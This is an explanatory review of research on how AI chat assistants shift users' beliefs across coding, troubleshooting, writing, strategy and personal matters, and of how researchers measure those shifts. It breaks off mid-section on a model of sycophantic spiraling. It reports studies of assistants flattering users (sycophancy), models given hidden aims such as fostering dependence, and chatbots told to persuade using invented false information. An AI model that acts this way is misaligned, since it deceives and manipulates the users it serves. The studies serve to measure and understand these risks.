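# How AI chat assistants shift users' reasoning and beliefs across different kinds of task

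## What it means for an assistant to shift a user's views

An AI chat assistant is a program that answers questions in conversation. It runs on a large language model, which developers train on enormous amounts of text and then train further to reply helpfully. The best-known assistants are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask them for help with faulty code, half-written essays, business plans and private troubles, and a user's view may move closer to the assistant's as they work through a question together. Psychologists and computer scientists have started to measure how far and how fast users' views shift, and whether they shift less when users can test the answer themselves.

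The founder of a small company that sells booking software to clinics might use an assistant for five tasks in a week, and these could shift different kinds of views. On Monday, one of her automated tests fails, meaning that a piece of code didn't produce the expected result. The assistant says the code miscounts the days in February, which may change her factual belief about how the code works. On Tuesday, her server is slow, and the assistant may give her a new diagnosis by pointing to the database. On Wednesday, she works on a policy memo about whether the law should make clinics keep patient records inside the country. The assistant may change her argument, including which reasons she finds strongest and perhaps which side she takes. On Thursday, she asks about selling in Germany, and the answer may change her forecast of the first year's customers. On Friday, she describes a quarrel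 with a friend who missed her birthday. That conversation could alter a value judgment (whether the friend behaved badly) or a self-description (whether she is too forgiving).

Her week covers the five domains in which researchers have looked for such changes: coding, technical troubleshooting, analytical writing, strategy and personal reflection.

### Learning, pull, confirmation and mere use

The founder may simply learn something. If she corrects the February line, reruns the test and sees it pass, she has a true belief, and her reasons for it don't depend on using the assistant again.

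An assistant exerts pull when it moves the user's view toward the position it states or implies, whether that position is right or wrong. Suppose she put the chance of fifty German customers at 30 per cent, reads a fluent answer that puts it at 60, and settles on 50 without learning any new facts about German clinics. Learning and pull overlap, because a person who learns a truth from an assistant has also moved toward its position. A researcher can't separate the two using the movement formulas in the next section without knowing the right answer. If the assistant had argued the opposite just as fluently, Monday's rerun would have exposed the bad advice because the fault would still have been in the code, but on Thursday her forecast would probably have gone down instead of up.

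Confirmation makes the user surer of what she already believed. She writes that her friend obviously doesn't value her, and the assistant agrees. The cause is sycophancy, the assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim, a preference or a self-assessment that called for correction, qualification or resistance. Its grading scheme therefore establishes how valid the user's claim is before judging the response, and has a separate label for personal experiences that no outsider can verify. The birthday quarrel falls close to that label, because nobody in the conversation knows why the friend stayed away, and so it is hard to say whether the agreement was misplaced.

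A user can also act on an assistant's answer without believing it. The founder pastes the assistant's closing paragraph into her memo and sends it, even though she thinks the paragraph is overstated. Someone who saw only the finished memo couldn't tell that her opinion hadn't changed, which is a persistent problem for any study that counts accepted answers.

### Belief offloading

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes how using an AI assistant can lead to lasting beliefs. It builds on the psychological concept of cognitive offloading, in which people spare their own memory or attention by relying on something outside the head, for example by saving passwords on a computer. Belief offloading is the special case in which a person relies on an outside source to form, keep or revise a belief. Unlike a password, a belief guides what the person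 goes on to think and do.

Guingrich and her co-authors set three conditions. The first is uptake, in which a person adopts a claim at least partly because of the assistant's output, rather than merely looking up something they already believed. The second is formation, which follows when the person reasons from the claim or acts on it. The third is integration, in which the claim persists after the conversation and influences their thinking or actions in other settings. One of their examples resembles the founder's Friday. A user asks for help wording a message to a romantic partner, which is ordinary cognitive offloading. But the assistant also validates the user's frustration and describes the partner's behaviour as inconsiderate. The user picks a fight because of this, and later bases decisions about the relationship on the belief that the partner doesn't respect them.

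They contrast offloading with delegation, which they describe as "research this; I'll decide". A founder who asks for the arguments on both sides of the patient-records question and then makes up her own mind has delegated. She has offloaded if she holds the conclusion mainly because the assistant endorsed it (pull), or if she sustains an existing conviction by going back to the assistant for reassurance (confirmation).

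The proposal is conceptual and includes no measurements, and its boundaries are less clear than the three numbered conditions suggest. The formal definition requires all three, but according to the discussion, uptake and formation may be enough. In another example, a newcomer to Cambridge keeps shopping at an upmarket grocer because an assistant recommended it, and it is hard to say what proposition that shopper has come to believe.

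Most of these changes would be slow. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) uses "drift" for change that builds up over repeated conversations, usually without the user noticing, and that probably would not have happened without the assistant. In this account, the user's existing beliefs shape her questions, the assistant fits its replies to her, some alternatives stop coming up, and her confidence rises although she has learned nothing new. The paper offers this as a framework of conjectures, but it includes confidence, as well as the content of a belief, among the things that can change.

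### Where an assistant's position comes from

An assistant can shift a user's views without holding opinions as a person does. Its position is the stance its answers tend to take, and each stage of training can affect that position. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then train it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then adjust it using people's choices between pairs of answers (preference tuning).

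*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) examined which stage of training most affects a model's stances by asking models 550 value-laden questions, such as whether to stop immigration, at intervals during fine-tuning and preference tuning. When a small Llama model was fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an earlier chatbot, the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, instead raised the average probability of a supportive stance by 0.15. Preference tuning rarely undid the stances set by fine-tuning, because the preferred and rejected answers in the standard datasets take nearly the same stances.

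Pretraining also seems to matter, though Bhatia and colleagues left it aside. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, 2026) compared ten reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters by scoring answers during preference tuning. Those built on Llama favoured "agency" and those built on Google's Gemma favoured "communion" (very roughly, getting ahead versus getting along), even where the preference data and training procedure were identical. A slant like this is a latent bias, meaning one that nobody asked for and that shows up in a model's ordinary answers.

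The company that deploys an assistant can also add deliberate slants through system instructions, which are text that it places before the conversation and that the user usually doesn't see. A consultancy could instruct its assistant to recommend caution about new markets, and a client asking about Germany would assume the caution came from analysis.

Training also makes assistants agreeable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a common explanation based on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widespread form of preference tuning. If raters reward answers that match the user's premise, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training the assistant on those scores amplifies the tendency. Raters' preferences may explain less of the effect than this implies. In three datasets of human choices, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preferred answer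 was more often the more agreeable one, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the margin was often widest where agreement was warranted. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Blank, Ying and colleagues even produced sycophantic models from preference data in which each example looked neutral on its own.

Part of the tendency appears before preference tuning. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from pretrained-only to fully trained, on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained-only models already leaned toward an answer that someone had named in the prompt, and leaned further when the source was a professor than when it was unreliable. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from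 the pretrained-only models but present in every later version.

This agreeable manner can weaken pull. Pull requires the user and the assistant to hold different positions, and a sycophantic assistant moves toward the user's. If the founder opens with "I think Germany is a mistake", the answer may lean her way, and if she disputes a figure, the assistant may withdraw it. She then gets confirmation where she might have met resistance. Information about the user can strengthen this effect. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points by placing a matching user profile directly before the question. Pull should therefore be strongest when the user has no view at the start or doesn't state it.

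A chatbot can sound agreeable without agreeing with the user, though, and an agreeable tone may increase its influence. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with chatbots, participants agreed more often with a warm chatbot specifically when its information was wrong.

### What makes an answer checkable

A checkable output is an answer whose correctness the user can test with reasonable effort and without relying on the assistant. Checkability is a matter of degree, and it varies widely across the founder's five questions.

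Code is near the top because she can run it, but running it tests only what she thought to test. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, gave six leading coding agents 450 tasks built around real security flaws. The instructions described the desired function but never mentioned security. The agents' code passed the functional tests on 73.6 to 91.3 per cent of tasks, but even the best agent's code was both functional and secure on only 25.1 per cent. A program that imports documents, for example, can handle every ordinary archive correctly and still let a malicious one write files where it shouldn't. Wu and colleagues chose known vulnerabilities and favoured difficult ones, so the gap in everyday code is probably smaller, but the founder still couldn't tell from passing functional tests whether her code was secure.

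Her slow server gives a weaker signal of whether the assistant is right. When she restarts the database and the pages load quickly again, the assistant's diagnosis seems proven, but the restart may have cleared a different fault. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a guide for the engineers who keep its services running, advises them to get a broken system working before they look for the cause, and warns that in live systems they can often find only probable causes. Several factors may be at work together, and reproducing the failure may mean taking the service down again. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a diagnostic assistant built for Meta's infrastructure, contrasts this work with coding, where an agent commonly has a repeatable test to satisfy. Incident investigators have no such test, and the cause of some incidents is never definitively established.

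They add that a lucky final answer can hide unreliable reasoning. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 reached the correct diagnosis on incomplete evidence in 33.1 per cent of cases on one of its simulated cloud systems. In an audit of such investigations, the usual failing was to stop at a telling error message without tracing it to its source. A user who checks only whether the diagnosis was right would trust the method as well.

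*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) observes that readers can verify some parts of a scientific paper by skimming it, while other parts require deep engagement with the argument's logic. The same is true of the policy memo. The founder can look up a cited statute in minutes, but she has to rebuild the argument herself to find out whether the conclusion follows, and that is much of the work she hoped to avoid.

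She can check her German forecast a year later, but one outcome is only weak evidence of whether 30 or 60 per cent was the better estimate. She may never be able to check her reading of the friend's motives. She could ask the friend, but people don't always know or admit why they stayed away.

The clause about not relying on the assistant also matters to the definition. Some participants in *The Decision to Verify* checked a claim by asking the chatbot that had supplied it. If the chatbot was wrong the first time, this gave them very little protection.

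### Two rival expectations about checking

Checks should limit drift, because a user who sees an answer fail should trust the next one less. Overreliance, or acting on the assistant's wrong answers, should then be rarer in coding than in personal reflection. Consistent with this, *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites earlier work showing that people rely on an AI more when checking its output takes more effort. Experienced programmers also seem to do the checking. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), 9 of the 13 developers observed carefully reviewed every change the AI made. That is a small sample, and these were professionals, who know what a bad change looks like.

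The rival expectation is that users who see an assistant succeed come to trust it and stop checking its work. A founder whose code runs stops reading it and assumes that even the parts the run did not cover are sound. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) gathered 518 firsthand accounts from people who build software by describing it to an AI. It found that uncritical trust was widespread, and that users skipped tests or handed the checking back to the AI. The most direct evidence is a user study by Perry and colleagues, which *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes in its review of research on machine-written code. Participants with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without, but were more likely to believe it was secure.

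Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger sample of 9,830 conversations with its assistant Claude. When Claude produced an artifact, such as code or a document, users were 5.2 percentage points less likely to identify missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning than when it did not. The comparison is correlational and, as Anthropic acknowledges, omits any checking done outside the chat. Users may have asked fewer questions because they ran the code or showed the draft to a colleague instead.

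Both expectations could hold for different parts of one answer, with the test catching the faults it covers but making the user less careful about the rest. They differ on what happens to trust after a successful check. If the founder's added trust is limited to what she tested, checkable tasks are comparatively safe. If it spreads, Monday's passing test makes her readier to accept Tuesday's diagnosis and Friday's account of her friend, and successful checks in the domains that have the best ones would contribute to drift in the domains that have none. Experiments with known right answers can test the narrower claim that checking an answer reduces overreliance on the assistant for that question. The spread of trust from one kind of task to another is much harder to observe, since a researcher would have to follow the same person across several of them.

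## How the shift is measured

Testing either expectation requires measuring how far a user moved, and researchers do this in ways that can rank the same two people differently. Suppose an engineer is investigating a server that keeps slowing down. She puts the chance of a memory leak, a fault in which a program keeps claiming memory without releasing it, at 30 per cent. Her assistant puts it at 90 per cent, and she settles on 60. A colleague who started at 85 per cent reads the same reply and settles on 88. The engineer moved ten times as far, but by one standard measure the colleague gave the assistant's opinion more weight.

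### Ratings before and after

The simplest method is to ask people to rate a claim, show them the assistant's reply and ask them again. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, gave 304 participants a slider that ran from 0 (certainly false, or completely disagree) to 100 (certainly true, or completely agree). It could not stop at 50, so everyone had to take a side. Subtracting 50 from each rating gives a score whose sign is the person's stance and whose distance from zero is the strength of the belief. If x₁ is the first score, x₂ the second, and a the assistant's stance (+1 when it supports the claim, −1 when it opposes it), then:

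belief shift = a × (x₂ − x₁)

belief switch = 1 if x₁ × x₂ is negative, otherwise 0

The engineer goes from −20 to 10, which is a belief shift of 30 and a switch. Her colleague goes from 35 to 38, which is a belief shift of 3 and no switch. The factor a makes the shift positive whenever someone moves toward the assistant, whichever side the assistant is on. The switch formula has no such factor, so it also counts a person who abandons a claim that the assistant supported. Wu and colleagues separate these cases by sorting each pair of ratings into five categories:

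| Category | What the person does | Example, if the assistant supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | Starts on the other side and crosses to the assistant's | 30 to 60 |
| Reinforcement | Starts on the assistant's side and becomes surer | 85 to 88 |
| Weakening | Stays on the other side but becomes less sure | 30 to 40 |
| Unchanged | Gives the same rating twice | 30 to 30 |
| Deviation | Moves away from the assistant's stance | 30 to 20 |

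Reinforcement counts as a positive belief shift, even though the person already agreed with the assistant. An average belief shift can therefore include both people the assistant persuaded and people whose existing views it strengthened.

The switch measure also ignores how far a belief moves, so it counts a move from 49 to 51 but not one from 98 to 52. Measuring the average belief shift as well can catch effects that the switch measure misses. In this experiment, a very confident tone increased the average shift but didn't significantly increase switches.

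The shift and the categories also depend on whether the user understood the reply. Participants misread the AI's stance in 9.8 per cent of trials. When Wu and colleagues re-sorted the answers by what participants thought the AI had said, deviations fell from 19.3 to 12.2 per cent of trials, so a substantial part of what looked like resistance was misunderstanding.

### Weight on advice

The second measure comes from research on how people use advisers, and it asks how much of the available distance a person covered:

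weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The engineer's weight on advice is (60 − 30) / (90 − 30), or 0.5, and her colleague's is (88 − 85) / (90 − 85), or 0.6. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully. Belief shift is the better guide to consequences, since the engineer may look in a different part of the system after a 30-point change, but her colleague probably won't after a 3-point change. Weight on advice better indicates how much each of them trusted the assistant relative to her own judgment.

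*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models a person's final estimate as an average of her own first estimate and the advice, each weighted by how precise she thinks it is. If the advice has a weight of w, she treats it as w / (1 − w) times as precise as her first estimate. The engineer treated the two as equally precise, while her colleague treated the assistant's advice as one and a half times as precise as her own estimate.

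The ratio becomes unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice. A third engineer who starts at 89 per cent and ends at 88 has a weight of −1. If she ends at 92 instead, her weight is 3. Her estimate barely moves in either case, but a few weights like these can distort an average. If she starts at exactly 90, the same figure as the advice, the formula divides by zero.

The measure also needs numerical advice, which conversations often don't supply. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied chats about how much of a possible prize to give to charity. Although the answer to that question is a sum of money, the chatbot named an amount in only 63.9 per cent of its chats, and human advisers did so in 33.3 per cent of theirs. Advice on whether a friend behaved badly may not include a number at all, in which case the measure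 can't be calculated.

### Follow rates on planted answers

Neither measure shows whether the user was right to change their view. If the server does have a memory leak, the engineer should have changed theirs more. Researchers can find out by choosing questions with known answers, having the assistant defend a wrong answer to some of them, and counting how many users adopt it.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured the shift with 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants answered all 30, discussed five with an assistant instructed to argue for a particular option, then answered those five again. The follow rate is the share of participants who end on the assistant's option. It should exclude those who had already chosen that option, since they had nothing to adopt. Researchers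 need to report the rate separately for right and wrong answers, because a user who always follows the assistant scores 100 per cent on both and would seem to have excellent judgement if the assistant happened to be accurate. The rate on wrong answers measures overreliance, and the gap between the two rates measures how well users tell good advice from bad.

Some people would have changed their answers without the assistant's influence. Jones and colleagues estimated how many with a chance baseline of (1 − c) / 2, where c is a person's confidence in their first answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is certain would never switch by chance, and someone who is purely guessing would switch half the time. Average confidence was 21 per cent on the final question, which mattered most for the study's hypotheses, so the baseline was about 40 per cent. When the assistant had been wrong in all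 four earlier conversations, people still switched to its answer in 61 per cent of the final disagreements, about 20 percentage points above the baseline.

The baseline is an assumption about how people guess. A group that answered the same questions twice without the assistant would have provided a measured baseline. Jones and colleagues told the model to persuade as effectively as it could and allowed it to invent false information, whereas an assistant that makes an ordinary error, such as miscounting the days in February, has no instruction to defend it. Follow rates from such experiments therefore probably reflect how people respond to deliberate persuasion more than how often they accept everyday errors. A person can also choose the assistant's option without believing in it much.

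### Shared words

Ratings and planted answers require the researcher to interrupt people with questions. A fourth measure needs only the text of the conversation. Linguistic convergence is the extent to which one speaker picks up the other's habits of wording:

convergence = P(reply uses a feature | partner has just used it) − P(reply uses the feature)

If an engineer uses a negation such as "not" or "never" in 40 per cent of her messages, but in 48 per cent of her replies to assistant messages that contain one, her score for negations is the difference, 0.08. A negative score would mean she avoids the assistant's wording. The score is calculated separately for each direction, so it distinguishes the user's adaptation to the assistant from the assistant's adaptation to the user.

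In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) measured how much users adapted their word choice to ChatGPT's in WildChat conversations. The study tracked classes of function words, such as pronouns, articles and negations, which people choose largely without noticing. It also tracked the 100 most frequent nouns, restricted where possible to nouns with a synonym, so that each use reflected a choice. Blevins calculated the same scores for everyday dialogues between people and for technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, and found that users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to one another.

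Users can share the assistant's words without sharing its beliefs. An engineer who writes "It can't be a memory leak, because memory use is flat" repeats the assistant's term while rejecting its diagnosis. Another might accept the diagnosis but write that "something is eating all the RAM". Two people discussing a database will both say "database" whatever they think of it. The formula also misses any adaptation to a feature that the assistant uses in every message. If every message from the assistant contains an article such as "the", the two probabilities are equal and the user's score is zero.

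A steady score also does not rule out drift in wording. Blevins points out that speakers who adapt at the same rate in every turn can still grow more alike over the conversation.

### Graded transcripts

Researchers study real use on a large scale by having language models grade thousands of conversations against written criteria. The ratings include disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The method works tolerably well for classifying what people said. Maier and colleagues had a model code their chats, asked a research assistant to code a tenth of them independently, and dropped five items on which the two had a Cohen's kappa below 0.60. Kappa measures agreement, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. When the model coded every chat again using only the remaining items, its results largely matched its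 first run, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.91.

Two graders can agree about a transcript and both be wrong about what the user came to believe. Checking their judgments requires both the transcript and the user's own ratings, which Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) collected for *The Hidden Puppet Master*. Their 1,035 participants rated a belief from 0 to 100, discussed a related everyday question with GPT-4o, and rated the belief again. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on it. The researchers then graded the transcripts using four existing schemes for detecting manipulation and deception, plus ratings of persuasiveness. Almost none of the scores tracked how far participants' beliefs had moved. The strongest correlation, for a general rating of persuasiveness from 1 to 5, was only 0.14.

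Asking models to predict the second rating directly worked better, with correlations between predicted and actual change of 0.38 to 0.46. Shen and colleagues conclude that the conversation itself contains a meaningful signal. That signal may be weaker than the correlations suggest, because the models also saw the user's first rating. A first rating of 5, for example, would be enough to predict that any change would be upward. The best model's typical error was 20 points, only slightly better than the error of about 22 points (the standard deviation of the actual changes) that would come from predicting the average change for everyone.

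### What else can produce a shift

To measure an assistant's effect by comparing answers before and after its use, researchers need to estimate how those answers would have changed without it. People may change a rating because they have had another minute to think, or because they set the slider carelessly the first time. Wu and colleagues showed an AI reply in every trial, so their experiment can compare detailed replies with brief ones but can't show how much of the average shift came from seeing a reply at all. Shen and colleagues report an average change of about 16 points ignoring direction, but the typical change was close to zero when direction was counted. Careless sliding alone would produce some of the 16 points, since a random move of 10 points in either direction counts as 10.

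In the charity study by Maier and colleagues, participants divided a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity after talking to a chatbot, another person, or nobody. They rated the chatbot's advice as far more convincing than the human advice, but these ratings were not matched by a clear difference in donations. Average donations were £25.80 after the chatbot, £28.30 after the human and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were small enough to be chance. The evidence that the chatbot had no effect is weak, though, and a modest reduction in giving remains possible. The average could also stay the same if the chatbot led some people to give more and others to give less.

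Regression to the mean produces apparent shifts when people start from extreme ratings. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), an audit of the financial advice that language models give, treats each stated answer as a true attitude plus random error. The reliability of the answers is the share of their variation that comes from true attitudes. In one survey panel, it was 0.47. At that reliability, people who first answer 20 points above the average will answer, on average, only about 9 points above it the next time (0.47 × 20), even without advice. Ratings taken minutes apart should agree better than that, but some movement toward the middle will remain. This movement can look like pull toward the assistant's view if the assistant disagreed with the person, or deviation from that view if it agreed.

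Regression to the mean is the biggest problem when researchers deliberately choose extreme answers. Jones and colleagues used each participant's most confident answers for the first four conversations and one of the least confident for the last. After the conversations, average confidence had fallen from 91 to 86 per cent on the first four questions and risen from 21 to 76 per cent on the last. Selection alone would push both numbers in those directions, but it is very unlikely to explain the full 55-point rise. Selection also doesn't undermine their comparison between reliable and unreliable assistants, because the same rule applied to both.

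Participants also guess what a study is about. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, participants could see their first rating on the slider while giving the second, and were then asked in each trial how much the AI had influenced them. Someone who works out the purpose may change their rating to seem open-minded or keep it to seem independent, so the direction of the error is hard to predict. Shen and colleagues tried to disguise the purpose with distractor questions. Asking participants to make real payments also helps, because giving money away to please a researcher costs them more than moving a slider.

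The assistant can also infer the purpose of the study. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) gave participants an editable opening message that told the chatbot they were taking part in a survey of their opinions. A model given this message may answer more evenly than it would if a founder asked for help with a memo.

The ends of the scale limit how far a person's rating can move. The engineer at 30 per cent could rise by 70 points, but her colleague at 85 could rise by only 15. People who already agree with the assistant have less than half the scale left to move along, while people who disagree have more than half, so those who disagree will tend to show larger shifts even if both groups trust the assistant equally. To reduce this problem, Shen and colleagues used a continuous slider instead of a few fixed steps, which records small changes better but still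 has a maximum of 100.

The main difficulty in comparing domains is that people choose what to ask about, and those who ask an assistant about faulty code differ from those who ask about a quarrel. If people asking about a quarrel change their views more, the cause may be that they had no way to test the answer, or that they were more upset, less sure of themselves or less familiar with the technology. Shen and colleagues let participants choose their own question, which keeps the conversations realistic but doesn't show which explanation is right. Hewitt and colleagues assigned topics at random, which removes this problem but means that people may be discussing matters they don't care about.

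Wu and colleagues went further by giving every participant both factual claims and opinions, but the two tasks still differed in more than whether the claim had a correct answer. In the factual task, the AI was always right and participants earned a bonus for accuracy, so they had good reasons to follow it that they lacked in the opinion task.

### Telling good influence from bad

A large shift can be an improvement, but ratings alone can't show whether people learned something or were merely swayed by the assistant. Policy questions have no answer key, so follow rates don't help either. Hewitt and colleagues instead propose judging an assistant by whether it moves people in the same direction as careful public discussion does.

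Hewitt and colleagues use the deliberative poll as their standard, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, let them debate in small groups and question competing experts, and survey them again. Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and the design of chatbots. They then had 4,088 Americans discuss the same topics with one of six models, except for a quarter of the participants, who chatted about travel instead.

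For each proposal, they compared the average change after the chatbot conversation with the average change in the original poll. The two were positively related for the proposals on American politics (p = 0.02) and for those on chatbots (p = 0.01). They found no such relation among people who had talked about travel. So the shift in the direction of the polls came from discussing the topic, not merely from using a chatbot or answering the survey twice.

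The argument also requires the premise that influence resembling deliberation is probably good. Hewitt and colleagues defend this premise by arguing that people can accept a fair procedure without agreeing in advance on the right conclusion. This is an advantage over having researchers grade the answers themselves. But the comparison covers only the direction of the average change, and very different processes can produce the same average. An assistant that frightened users with invented statistics could match the polls perfectly. Hewitt and colleagues accept that the mechanisms may differ and say that developers shouldn't train models to score well on the benchmark.

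Hewitt and colleagues' own data give a reason for doubt. Deliberation in the polls reduced the standard deviation of participants' opinions by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. The chatbot conversations were followed by an increase of 0.11 for the political proposals and 0.10 for the proposals about chatbots, although the difference from the travel group fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not shrink after the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible cause but did not test it. Hearing from people who disagree is much of what makes deliberation seem legitimate, and a conversation with an agreeable assistant may not provide that.

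The polls are an imperfect standard. Someone has to choose the briefing materials, and an assistant with newer or better information might rightly move people in the opposite direction. Agreement between the organisers' experts and the models is also weaker evidence if the experts and the models' training text reflect the same body of opinion.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) instead defines manipulation by its method, as persuasion that deliberately undermines honesty, transparency and the person's autonomy. By that definition, the invented statistics are harmful whichever way they move people's opinions, and an honest argument is not harmful even if it moves people away from the poll result. This seems closer to what is wrong with manipulation, but it requires a judgment about every conversation, and Shen and colleagues' results show that spotting manipulative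 language is a poor way to find the people whose beliefs changed. *DeliberationBench* is best used as a warning sign on policy topics, where a large mismatch with the polls needs explaining but a match is only mildly reassuring. It can't be applied to the founder's quarrel with her friend, because there is no poll to compare with.

### The lack of a common scale

None of the studies above measures coding, troubleshooting, analytical writing, strategy and personal reflection on one scale. Shen and colleagues came closest, using the same slider for questions about careers and education, money, privacy, health and relationships. They did not cover coding, and their questions were not equivalent. Differences between the statements accounted for 23 per cent of the variation in participants' first ratings, so people in different domains began with different amounts of room to shift their ratings.

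Shifts are much harder to compare across tasks when one of the tasks is coding. Suppose one study finds that users move 10 points toward an assistant's opinion on data laws, and another finds that programmers accept 60 per cent of its code changes. The 10 points are the distance between two reported beliefs, while the acceptance rate measures actions with no earlier belief to compare them with, because a programmer who asks for a function usually has no other version in mind. She may also accept the code without believing that it works, planning to test it and discard it if it fails. A high acceptance rate may simply mean that the code was good, and the rate also depends on how the assistant divides its work, since the same rewrite can arrive as one change or as ten.

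Converting the results to standard deviations would give them a common unit but wouldn't solve this problem. A 5-point shift would then look large in a group whose members nearly agree and small in a deeply divided group, even if every person moved by the same amount.

A better design would ask participants how likely a specific claim is to be true, both before and after the conversation. The claim might be that a code change fixes a fault, that a memory leak is slowing the server, or that Germany will bring in fifty customers in the first year. The same people would do every task, the assistant would argue for or against each claim at random, and some participants would give both ratings without an assistant. Researchers could then compare belief shifts and the weight people give to advice across at least coding, troubleshooting and strategy. Even then, giving advice equal weight in two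 tasks wouldn't mean people were equally gullible in both, because an assistant that is usually right about code deserves more weight on code than on customers in Germany. The design would still suit value judgments and self-descriptions poorly, since most people don't attach a probability to a claim like "my friend behaved badly".

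## What formal models predict about repeated conversation

Formal models avoid the problem of having no common scale by using a hypothetical user. The modeller decides what the user believes, how she interprets each reply and what is true, then works out how repeated conversation would change her beliefs. The results show what would happen to people who reasoned in a given way, but not whether real people reason that way.

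### Repeated replies and independent tests

Most of these models use Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. The rule is simplest in odds, where 50 per cent is odds of 1 (one to one) and 75 per cent is odds of 3. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Then:

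new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the founder of the booking company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a code change has fixed a fault. Her assistant says it has, a reply she considers 1.5 times as likely if the fault is fixed as if it isn't. Her odds rise from 1 to 1.5, which is a probability of 60 per cent. She rephrases the question four times and gets four more supportive replies. If she treats all five as independent, her odds reach 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which is a probability of 88 per cent. But if the later replies only restate the first, they add no evidence, and her estimate should stay at 60 per cent.

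*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states the rule formally. Further reports of an observation already counted should not change the odds, and a new observation should have the same effect however often someone has repeated the old one. The formula also covers separate observations from a single source whose reliability is uncertain. One observation from a source that has been right five times and wrong three times gets a likelihood ratio of 1.5, but five new observations from it justify only 82 per cent confidence, because any doubt about the source applies to all five.

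The assistant may not help much in spotting repetition. Huang and colleagues tested two small language models on sets of reports labelled as new or relayed. After ordinary training on the task, eight relays of old evidence still moved the models' answers by about one unit of log-odds on average, enough to raise a belief from 50 to 73 per cent. Further training aimed at repetition removed about nine-tenths of that movement.

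Suppose the founder runs a careful test that passes 95 per cent of the time when the fix works and 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 5/90, or 1/18, and lowers her confidence that the fix works from 88 per cent to about 30. If the assistant writes the test, the test may check only the cases that the assistant's own code handles. Suppose this weaker test still passes 95 per cent of the time when the fix works, but also passes 70 per cent of the time when it doesn't. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 95/70, or about 1.4, which is lower than the ratio she gave a single supportive reply.

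| Evidence | Belief if she counts all five replies (%) | Belief if she counts them once (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 88 | 60 |
| Careful test fails | 30 | 8 |
| Careful test passes | 99 | 93 |
| Weak test fails | 56 | 20 |
| Weak test passes | 91 | 67 |

The careful test corrects her belief but doesn't undo the double counting, so she ends at 30 per cent instead of 8. The most dangerous error is to mistake the weak test for the careful one. If she does this and also counts all five replies as separate evidence, a pass raises her belief to 99 per cent when the evidence supports only 67.

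### An agreeable chatbot and an ideal reasoner

The founder's example takes the supportive replies as given. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a chatbot whose replies depend on what the user has just said. "Delusional spiraling" is the paper's term for cases in which people become dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with a chatbot.

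In the model, a user is unsure about a yes-or-no fact, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50 per cent. In each round she states an opinion at random in proportion to her belief, so if she is 70 per cent sure of something, she asserts it 70 per cent of the time. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence and reports one. Each piece has a 60 per cent chance of pointing toward the truth, which again gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5. In a fixed share of rounds the chatbot is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, inventing it if necessary. In the other rounds it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming the chatbot is always impartial.

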